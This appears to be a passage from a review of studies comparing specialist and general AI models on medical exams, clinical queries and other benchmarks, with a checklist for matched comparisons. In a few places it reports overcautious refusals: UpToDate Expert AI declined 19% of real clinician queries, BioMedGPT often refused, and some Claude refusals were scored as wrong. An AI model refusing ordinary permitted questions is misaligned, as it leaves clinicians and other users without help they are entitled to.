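The researchers did not run Med-PaLM 2 with Medprompt; they took its scores from Google's papers. If Medprompt had raised Med-PaLM 2's score to 93%, the conclusion would have been that medical training and good prompting both help. The experiment shows that a strong general model with a good prompt could beat the best specialist of 2023, but it does not show that the specialist's training was useless. *OpenMedLM* (2024) also reports, for open-source models, that prompting can beat fine-tuning on medical questions.

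### Held-out questions

To avoid overfitting their prompt to the questions they had tried it on, Nori, Lee and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and did not look at it until they had settled on Medprompt. GPT-4 with Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the questions they had set aside and 90.6% on the rest, so there was no sign of overfitting.

This check does not show whether GPT-4 had already seen the questions during training, since the hidden questions came from the same public benchmarks. A test for memorised text found no evidence that it had, though such a test cannot rule it out. GPT-4 had also done similarly well on licensing-exam questions behind a paywall.

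### o1-preview with and without Medprompt

A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, tested the reasoning model o1-preview. By then a specialist had retaken the lead on MedQA, as Google's Med-Gemini, which was fine-tuned on medical data and could search the web, had scored 91.1%. The researchers compared o1-preview with general models on MedQA and on a Japanese medical licensing exam. These are the scores, in per cent:

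| Model and prompt | MedQA | Japanese exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| o1-preview, zero-shot | 96.0 | 98.2 |

The researchers used the Japanese exam to check whether o1-preview's high scores came from memorised questions. The exam took place in February 2024, after the cutoff date for the model's training data. They kept 275 five-option questions in the original Japanese, leaving out those with images or more than one correct answer. o1-preview got about 270 right, or about 98%, and the pass mark is usually about 80%. Its high scores therefore cannot depend only on having memorised old benchmarks, although the exam may resemble those of earlier years, which could have been in the training data.

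Most of Medprompt's components did little to improve o1-preview's scores. Adding five exemplars significantly lowered its MedQA score over three runs, and across the benchmarks exemplars generally made no difference or lowered scores. A prompt written specially for medical questions helped slightly, while voting over shuffled answer options raised the score on every benchmark.

Prompt wording could still change how long o1-preview reasoned. The model reasoned for longer, and its accuracy tended to be higher, when the prompt told it to take as much time as it needed than when the prompt described an emergency and demanded a quick answer.

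Higher scores on MedQA cost more. Running the whole benchmark cost about $5 with GPT-4o and ordinary exemplars (88%), about $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and about $500 with a vote over five o1-preview answers (96%). Further gains would be hard to interpret because some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

Across the two studies, the lead passed from a specialist to a general model, back to a specialist and then to a general model again. Each new leader was newer than the system it replaced, so the sequence could reflect overall progress in language models more than any lasting advantage of one approach.

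### Two clinical tools against three general models

By 2025, many doctors were using commercial AI tools made for medicine. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature and is free for verified US clinicians. UpToDate Expert AI is a subscription service from the makers of a long-established medical reference. Both are built on language models but are more than fine-tuned models. They may combine medical training, a search system and hidden instructions, but their makers do not disclose the full design.

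*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed both tools on questions from MedQA and HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, which evaluators mark against criteria written by doctors. After peer review, the researchers repeated the comparison with newer general models and added a third stage. *Nature Medicine* published the new version in June 2026.

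The evaluation had three stages, Dennstädt writes in *Medicine*: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench questions and 100 real queries that clinicians at the New York hospital group NYU Langone had put to its internal GPT system. Twelve US physicians rated the answers to the real queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. This stage also included the AI summaries from Google Search.

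| System | MedQA, % | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real queries, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

All three general models outscored the specialist systems at every stage, but the MedQA results only partly support the idea that they are better as a group. Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which is well within sampling error.

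The gap on HealthBench was much larger, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also formed the panel that marked the answers. An anonymous referee objected to this, and to testing OpenAI's model on OpenAI's benchmark. In their replies, published in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers agree to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed less about individual answers. Their agreement on those was only 0.10 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were by a single point, and much of this noise averages out over the 300 ratings per system.

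The low averages of the two tools may have different causes. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity (2.84), and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the real queries, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. If each refusal received the lowest mark, its other answers averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. A doctor may reasonably count refusals against a tool, but they are not evidence of poor medical knowledge.

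### Browsers, APIs and the dispute

The same referee objected that the researchers had typed questions for the clinical tools into a web browser but sent those for the general models through an API, a direct connection for programs. A web page may add hidden instructions, shorten answers or apply its own safety rules. The referee argued that the score differences therefore could not be attributed to "clinical" and "generalist" ability.

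Vishwanath and colleagues accepted this limitation but replied that the clinical tools had no public API. They also argued that a hospital can use a general model through its API, whereas doctors have to use the clinical tools without modification. They declined the referee's suggestion to match the length or format of the answers, because layout affects how useful an answer is to a doctor. This is a good defence of the study as a comparison of products, but it leaves open how much of the gap is due to the underlying models.

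The test dates also differed on MedQA and HealthBench, where the tools' answers dated from autumn 2025 and the general models' from February 2026. The researchers queried every system in February 2026 for the real clinical questions, which is another reason to give that stage more weight.

The dispute became public after publication. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". The company said that the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, a senior member of the team, replied that they stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. If OpenEvidence did refuse such a request, that supports the researchers' claim that they could not get API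 access.

UpToDate criticised the small sample and said that others could not reproduce the study because the researchers had published only some of the real queries. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, nevertheless considered the real queries the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that ratings of this kind favour general models because these models write more fluently.

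### A study with the opposite result

Later in June 2026, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with three general models and found that OpenEvidence was best. They used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and reached every system through an API, with web search switched on for the general models. In each comparison, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one or called them equal. The main measure was

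win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

These are the results for accuracy and usefulness in clinical care, in percentage points, when physicians saw the answers without citations:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Answer length probably explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. It gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. Length cannot explain OpenEvidence's lead over the other two models, whose answers were about as long.

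OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. About half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also came first among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

Using an API for every system removed the imbalance that the referee had criticised, but the questions, physicians, rating method and most of the general models had changed too, so this does not prove that the imbalance caused the earlier result. In both studies, the real queries came from a product related to the winning side, and doctors may use different tools for different questions. Rodman, for example, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a difficult case to a general model.

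However, the source of the questions cannot be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on those too, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. In the earlier study, it trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. That study used fixed marking criteria, a browser and an older version of OpenEvidence, any of which could have contributed to the reversal. The two teams could narrow down the causes by running each other's questions through the same versions of all the systems.

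Medical systems also scored highest in a third comparison, from November 2026. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. The medical model Baichuan-M4 came first with 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by OpenEvidence with 0.449 and the general model Kimi-K3 with 0.446. The researchers used OpenEvidence through its website, so it does not always score below general models when tested that way.

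OpenEvidence's rank depended heavily on the task. It came first at interpreting laboratory reports but seventh on short cases that stated the clinical question. Answers also earned points for naming a supporting source, although the prompts included no instruction to do so. This could favour a tool designed to cite its evidence.

### Results outside general medicine

General models also outscored specialist models in a test of laboratory science. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about experimental results, such as spectra and microscope images, in chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four models with special scientific training averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, compared with 29.0% for the best specialist.

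All four specialists belong to the Intern family, so the result is weak evidence about scientific training by other developers. The researchers ran the specialists at their default settings but ran several of the general models at their maximum reasoning setting. They also tested three of those general models at the default setting but reported only the scores from the maximum. However, they counted refusals by Claude models as wrong answers, which lowered the average for general models.

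In *GastroGPT* (2025), experts gave a model customised for gastroenterology an average of 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, while general models received between 5.6 and 7.8. The specialist model outscored them on six of seven tasks, but the study was small and the developers had designed the model for that kind of work.

### Why the cause remains open

A specialist model can score lower than a general model even if its extra training worked. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and raises its score on a medical test from 80% to 85%, while a newer and larger general model scores 88%. The specialist is three points behind, although fine-tuning added five points. If the company had started with a model that already scored 85% and fine-tuning had added nothing, the published scores would be the same.

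To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the score of the model the specialist was made from. Outsiders do not know which model OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI was made from. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that the size and broad training of the general models may matter more than medical tuning, but acknowledge that they cannot establish why the tools did worse.

Differences in computation and prompting effort also complicate these comparisons. Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 calls per question and Medprompt used five, while o1-preview did much of its extra work inside a single call. Microsoft developed Medprompt for GPT-4, whereas Feng and colleagues did little to adapt their prompts to the general models and say that better prompts might have improved the results. A hospital choosing between finished products can still use such comparisons if they cover the kinds of question it deals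 with and the current versions of the products. A developer deciding whether to pay for medical training needs a comparison with the same base model. In *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model trained for counselling beat its original version by 62 wins to 25.

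## Specialist and general models under matched conditions

Researchers can often test an open-weight specialist model against the model it came from, because many developers start from a public model such as Llama and disclose which one they used. If both models answer the same questions, with equally good prompts and equally strict marking, any difference in their scores should come from the extra training.

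### Ten medical models and their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compares seven medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. The extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), compares ten and adds fine-tuning and questions about patients' records. Both also include two medical models that read images.

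The ten language models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and derive from Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral. Their developers trained these general models further on medical material, which in most cases was mainly research articles from the PubMed database. Jeong and colleagues tested the models on 13 sets of exam-style questions, including MedQA and nine MMLU subjects, and on eight datasets built from clinical notes. The clinical tasks included deciding whether a note showed that the patient had diabetes and working out what an abbreviation stood for.

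The researchers chose a separate prompt for each model. They drew ten prompt layouts at random, added one of their own, and drew ten sets of three examples, which gave 110 combinations. They tried the combinations on up to 500 validation questions and kept the one that gave the model its highest score. For zero-shot tests, they searched only the layouts. If a developer had recommended a layout for its medical model, the researchers used that layout.

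They then calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models in a pair on the same n test questions:

difference = (1/n) × Σ (medical model's mark − general model's mark)

They used a bootstrap to estimate how much of a difference could be chance. 10,000 times, they drew as many questions as the test set contains, at random and allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. The middle 95% of these differences form the confidence interval. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if it was all below, and otherwise tied. For example, suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, only the medical model is right on 55 questions and only the general model on 40. The medical model leads by 1.5 points, but the interval runs from about −0.4 to 3.4, so this is a tie.

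The table shows how often the medical models won, tied and lost, in per cent of all comparisons.

| Task and prompt | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Exam-style questions, three exemplars | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three exemplars | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical images, zero-shot | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
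| Medical images, three exemplars | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |

In every row, the medical models lost more often than they won. The worst result, on clinical notes with three exemplars, comes from only 30 comparisons, of which the medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. Five of the eight datasets could not be used because their notes were too long to fit in the prompt with exemplars. Two of the remaining three are about abbreviations, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models read a full patient record.

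Some of the medical models' losses were failures to answer in the right form. The marking rule gave no credit to an answer that matched more than one option, and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which often refused or wrote irrelevant text, lost on all eight clinical datasets zero-shot. When Jeong and colleagues instead took the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, it won on four and lost on three. Across all the models with three exemplars, this change cut losses on exam-style questions from 38.2% to 14.6% and raised ties to 74.2%, while on clinical notes it cut losses to 43.3% and raised wins to 33.3%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that medical training rarely helped than that it did harm.

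Some of the wins may also have come from learning to follow instructions rather than from medical knowledge. Two medical models derived from Llama 2 70B were compared with it zero-shot on eight datasets of clinical notes. Clinical-Camel-70B won on seven and Med42-v1-70B on six, and neither lost on any. But Llama 2 70B is a base model, while the training material for both medical models included conversations or questions with answers. Exemplars give a base model some of the same help. With three exemplars in the prompt, Clinical-Camel lost on two datasets and tied on the third, although Med42-v1 still won on two.

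### A prompt tuned for one side

Jeong and colleagues also compared the models using a prompt chosen only for the specialist. When each model used a prompt chosen for it, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its 11 comparisons on exam-style questions with three exemplars and lost four. When both models used the prompt that was best for Clinical-Camel, it won six and lost none. The best prompt layouts for the two models hardly differed. In one example, Clinical-Camel did best when the label before the question was the word "Question" in double asterisks followed by an equals sign, while Llama 2 did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

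Tuning the prompt for only one of two equally good models could give that model a lead of about five points. Suppose the choice of prompt moves each model's score with a standard deviation of two points, and a prompt that suits one model is no more likely than any other to suit the second. The best of 110 prompts will then score about 2.5 standard deviations, or five points, above the average. The lead would be smaller in practice, because a few hundred validation questions cannot reliably identify the best prompt.

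Leaving out the significance tests exaggerates the benefit further. When Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, the medical model's zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam-style questions, from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images. Part of the increase on exam-style questions came from dropping the test, because more than half of those comparisons had been ties, and without a test nearly every tie becomes a win or a loss. For LLaVA-Med, one of the image models, dropping the test alone raised the win rate with three exemplars from 12.5% to 62.5%. Five of the eight datasets used to evaluate LLaVA-Med had only 25 test questions each.

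These shortcuts were common. Jeong and colleagues checked how the developers of nine medical models or model families had tested them. Six compared the model with its own base model, two of those partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none tested for statistical significance.

### The gain that survives fine-tuning

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions before testing them. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and searched for the best training settings for each model.

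The medical models did better on exam-style questions, winning 14 of 26 comparisons, tying 12 and losing none, but their average lead was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, both kinds of model did well, and 90.7% of comparisons were ties.

BioMedGPT-LM-7B shows why results before and after fine-tuning can differ so much. With three exemplars, it lost on 12 of the 13 sets of exam-style questions. After fine-tuning, it won on three of the four sets that had enough training questions and tied on the fourth. Its medical training had apparently given it some useful knowledge but made it worse at answering in the required form, which fine-tuning corrected.

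The gain from medical training was only 1.6 points, perhaps because the general models had already been trained on much of the same material. Jeong and colleagues point out that datasets commonly used to train general models often include PubMed articles. They also acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results from LoRA. All the questions had fixed answers, so the study doesn't show whether medical training helps a model advise a patient or write discharge instructions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

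### Gemma and MedGemma with and without sources

In more recent pairs, the specialist model has sometimes scored higher than the general one and sometimes lower. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, May 2026) compared Google's Gemma 27B with its medical version, MedGemma 27B. The models wrote the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Three other language models marked the conclusions from 0 to 5, and the table gives the average marks.

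| Material given to the model | MedGemma | Gemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.17 | 1.77 | 0.40 |
| Title and five search results per query | 2.68 | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| Title and ten search results per query | 2.46 | 2.31 | 0.15 |
| Title and summaries of all the right studies | 2.72 | 2.58 | 0.14 |

MedGemma's lead was significant when the models had only the title (0.40), but not when they had all the right studies (0.14, p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues conclude that providing sources largely cancels the benefit of medical training. That is plausible, since a model given the evidence relies less on recall, but they did not test whether the lead shrank. Their figures imply standard errors of about 0.14 for the first lead and 0.07 for the second. If the two errors are independent, the drop is about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold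 for significance. MedGemma also kept most of its lead with five search results per query, which is closer to how a real system would work.

Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science scored a sample of 20 meta-analyses. They also scored MedGemma higher when the models had only the title, by 0.43 points. This lead was as large as the one in the language models' scores, so it was probably not significant because the sample was small.

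The two models are well matched in architecture and size, and both went through the same procedure, though without a separate prompt search for each. MedGemma scored higher whenever the two had the same material. Giving sources only to Gemma, the general model, would misleadingly make it look better, since it scored 2.58 with all the right studies while MedGemma scored 2.17 with only the title.

### A medical model that sees jargon everywhere

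*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a medical version, UltraMedical, on two tasks based on clinical notes. In one, the models chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. Llama scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference of about 30 questions out of 1,495, and the confidence intervals overlap.

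The other task was to identify which terms in a note were jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1% on 2,990 terms. Llama alone was right on 368 terms and UltraMedical alone on 197, so McNemar's test gives a z of 171/√565 = 7.2, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The errors on those terms suggest that the models had different thresholds for calling a term jargon. UltraMedical mistook ordinary words, such as "tablet" in a list of medicines, for jargon in 367 of its 368 errors, while Llama failed to recognise jargon in 196 of its 197. Half of the terms in the test were jargon, so neither model did much better than guessing. UltraMedical's lower score therefore doesn't mean that it understood the words less well. When Keng and Sun used 1,200 labelled examples to adjust how strongly each part of the network influenced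 the answer, UltraMedical's score rose to 56.1%, while Llama's fell by a point. Contextual calibration, which corrects a similar bias towards certain labels in GPT-3, might also have narrowed the gap.

This pair is less closely matched than MedGemma and Gemma. Keng and Sun caution that they did not control UltraMedical's training data or method, so they cannot attribute its scores to medical training itself. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results were too unreliable to use.

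### A fitness model and its general rival

Specialist training brought a larger gain in *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (Zhao, Yang and Jiang, July 2026). The researchers turned the general model Qwen3-8B into a fitness model, FitOne-8B, by continuing its training on 30 billion tokens of fitness and general text, then fine-tuning it on questions with worked reasoning, and then using reinforcement learning. The average score rose from 51.6% to 56.8% on one professional exam for fitness trainers and from 69.6% to 78.5% on another.

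Both models were also fine-tuned for six areas of these exams. Even without this fine-tuning, FitOne beat the fine-tuned Qwen3 in all six. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for the three areas with the largest gaps.

| Exam area | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | FitOne-8B | FitOne-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise prescription and implementation | 45.9 | 50.2 | 56.4 | 60.5 |
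| Programme design | 69.0 | 73.4 | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Exercise technique | 64.1 | 72.1 | 79.7 | 83.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two models in the same condition. Across all six areas, FitOne led by an average of 7.3 points before the models were fine-tuned for the exams and 7.1 points afterwards. Fine-tuning barely changed this lead, whereas it reduced the losses of BioMedGPT-LM-7B.

It is harder to say how much of FitOne's lead came from knowledge of fitness, because its training also included general text and reasoning problems. Its average on general benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, rose from 67.9% to 70.8%, so some of the gain on the fitness exams may reflect better reasoning. The reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions, which could have helped its exam scores too.

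Zhao and colleagues also tested versions of the model without some of the training stages. Without the first stage, which trained the model on fitness texts, the scores were 54.1% and 75.3%. That stage therefore added 2.7 of the 5.2 points gained on one exam and 3.2 of the 8.9 gained on the other. The rest came from the later stages, which trained the model to reason about fitness questions and answer them.

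Other omissions make the result less certain. The paper does not describe the data used to fine-tune the models for the exams, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3 had enough to catch up. It also reports no significance tests and no check for exam questions in FitOne's training data.

This result may differ from that of Jeong and colleagues more because of the kind of training than because of the field. Most of their medical models were trained mainly on research articles, while FitOne was also trained to answer questions.

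### The same labelled examples in the prompt or in training

A fair comparison of exemplars with fine-tuning would use one model, one set of labelled examples and one set of test questions.

Two older papers show what difference this makes. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on a few dozen examples per task, and it did better than the much larger GPT-3 with exemplars in its prompt. But T0 had already been trained on many other tasks phrased as instructions, so the use of the examples was not the only difference between the two models. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on the same models with the same number of examples. They tested the models on questions of a different kind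 from the examples, where many researchers had expected exemplars in the prompt to have the advantage. The two methods did about equally well, and the results of both varied a great deal.

Fine-tuning did much better than prompting in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025). Members of a German survey panel had explained in their own words why they took part. The researchers asked GPT-4o to sort these answers into 22 categories, such as interest, money or helping science, and compared its choices with human experts'. They scored the results by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 zero-shot, 0.71 with exemplars and 0.87 after fine-tuning.

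The few-shot prompt had 22 exemplars, one for each category, whereas fine-tuning used 4,048 labelled answers. The researchers tested the few-shot prompt on all 5,072 answers, including the exemplars, but tested the fine-tuned model only on the 1,024 not used for training. The 16-point gap therefore shows what about 4,000 more labelled answers can add, but not whether fine-tuning raises the score more per labelled answer.

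A support vector machine, an older, standard classification method that cannot write text, had also done well with that much data, reaching a median F1 of 0.83 after training on about 5,000 answers from the same survey. GPT-4o's median was at most 0.72 with exemplars and 0.88 after fine-tuning.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement with fine-tuning came from two catch-all categories. Human coders had put replies such as "don't know" and "???" under "no reason", but without fine-tuning GPT-4o left more than 60% of the answers in this category unclassified. This was probably because a single exemplar did not teach it the coders' convention for such replies, rather than because the replies were hard to interpret. Fine-tuning also brought large gains in six other categories but only minor ones in the rest, partly because exemplars had already worked well there.

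A fairer test would put all 4,048 labelled answers in the prompt. If each took 20 tokens, they would fill about 81,000 tokens, which is within GPT-4o's limit of 128,000. Many-shot prompts have also worked well on other tasks with many categories. But classifying the 1,024 test answers one at a time would mean processing about 83 million tokens, while the fine-tuned model needs only the short zero-shot prompt. Repeating the test with 22, 200 and 2,000 labelled answers would show at what point, if any, fine-tuning becomes worthwhile.

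### Practice in the test's task

Fine-tuning can also reveal differences in how much the models had already been trained for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that these differences are common and distort comparisons between models. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, rewrite web pages as questions and answers, or choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. They call all of this training on the test task. The model never sees the test questions themselves, so this is not cheating, but a model that has had a lot of this training can beat an equally able one that has had little.

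They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, with five exemplars. They estimated the computation used to train each model as

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters that trained on 2 trillion tokens, for example, used about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The researchers then fitted the models' accuracy, A, to the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

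Here r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the point above which models do better than guessing. Above c, accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the computation, at a rate of α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. The cutoff is November 2023 because developers began to describe practices of this kind around then, and moving it by a few months made no real difference.

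Next, they fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The table shows the newer models' lead before and after this fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Lead before fine-tuning | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

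Neither lead was significant after fine-tuning. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks. Exemplars were no substitute for this training, since all the models had five in the prompt before fine-tuning and the newer ones were still far ahead.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of only the older models. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

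The other experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by the full text of each answer. The newer models had no significant lead under this scoring, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options with letters, as in MMLU. Memorised answers would probably have helped under both layouts, so the newer models seem to have been better at the lettered format itself.

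The argument also bears on claims that some abilities emerge suddenly once a model is large enough. Small models often score no better than chance on MMLU, as the smaller versions of GPT-3 did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the sudden jump in scores gradually disappeared with more training on the task, because smaller models began to score above chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a similar shift. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, fine-tuning on all the available data shifted the jump to below the level of the weakest model studied.

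### Objections to training every model alike

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that evaluators give all models the same practice by fine-tuning them on the same relevant data before testing them. They acknowledge some practical problems in a longer version of the paper. Levelling the models generally takes a lot of fine-tuning, which adds to the cost of an evaluation. Suitable data may be expensive or may not exist. If a developer has trained its model on private data for the task, outsiders may not be able to give the other models equivalent practice.

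One could also object that the procedure tests a different model from the one people use. A hospital that plans to use a model as released needs to know how well that version works, including the effect of any training its developer gave it on similar tasks. If the hospital plans to fine-tune the model first, the score after fine-tuning is more useful.

The mathematics results can also be interpreted differently, because training on 600,000 problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. If newer models did better on GSM8K because their training included more mathematics, their higher scores arguably reflect a real improvement in ability, even though fine-tuning lets older models catch up. The same applies to medicine, since exam questions contain medical facts. This argument is weaker for MMLU, because on ARC and HellaSwag the newer models' lead depended on the layout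 of the questions.

The experiment with copies of the older models shows that practice alone can produce a lead about as large as that of the newer models. It does not prove that practice produced the newer models' lead, since their developers may have changed other things at the same time. Models trained with more computation still scored higher after fine-tuning, so the test still separated strong models from weak ones.

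It is less clear how well the proposal would work for the leading models of 2026. The study also found similar results with 36 instruction-tuned models and five more benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but all the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders often cannot fine-tune a commercial model, or can do so only through the developer's service. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on short answers might also make it less likely to reason at length.

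Jeong and colleagues in effect applied the proposal to specialist models by fine-tuning both models in each pair on the same exam questions. The 1.6-point gain is therefore probably the best available estimate of how much continued training on medical text improved general models of that generation, at least on exam questions.

### A checklist for a matched comparison

No comparison described here meets all of these conditions, but readers can still use the conditions to judge how much of a reported difference between a specialist and a general model comes from the specialist training.

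1. Test the specialist against the exact model its developer started from. If the extra training also taught it to follow instructions or to reason, add a third version that has had only that part of the training.
2. Search for a prompt for each model separately, with the same number of candidates and the same labelled questions. Report the scores under one common prompt as well.
3. Allow both models the same reasoning effort, token limit, number of attempts, tools and sources. If one of them can search the literature, so should the other.
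4. Mark the answers by the same rule, and report how many were unreadable or were refusals. With open-weight models, check whether the result changes when the most probable option counts as the answer.
5. When comparing exemplars with fine-tuning, count every labelled example, including those used to choose the prompt, and use the same test questions for both.
6. If possible, fine-tune both models on the same practice questions and report the scores before and after. A lead that disappears may have come from familiarity with the task.
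7. Check the training data of both models for the test questions, or use questions written after the training ended.
8. Analyse the difference question by question, and report ties as well as wins and losses. Across dozens of datasets, allow for the few significant results that chance alone would produce.
9. Include tasks that resemble the intended use. A model's score on a medical licensing exam may not show how well it reads a patient's notes.
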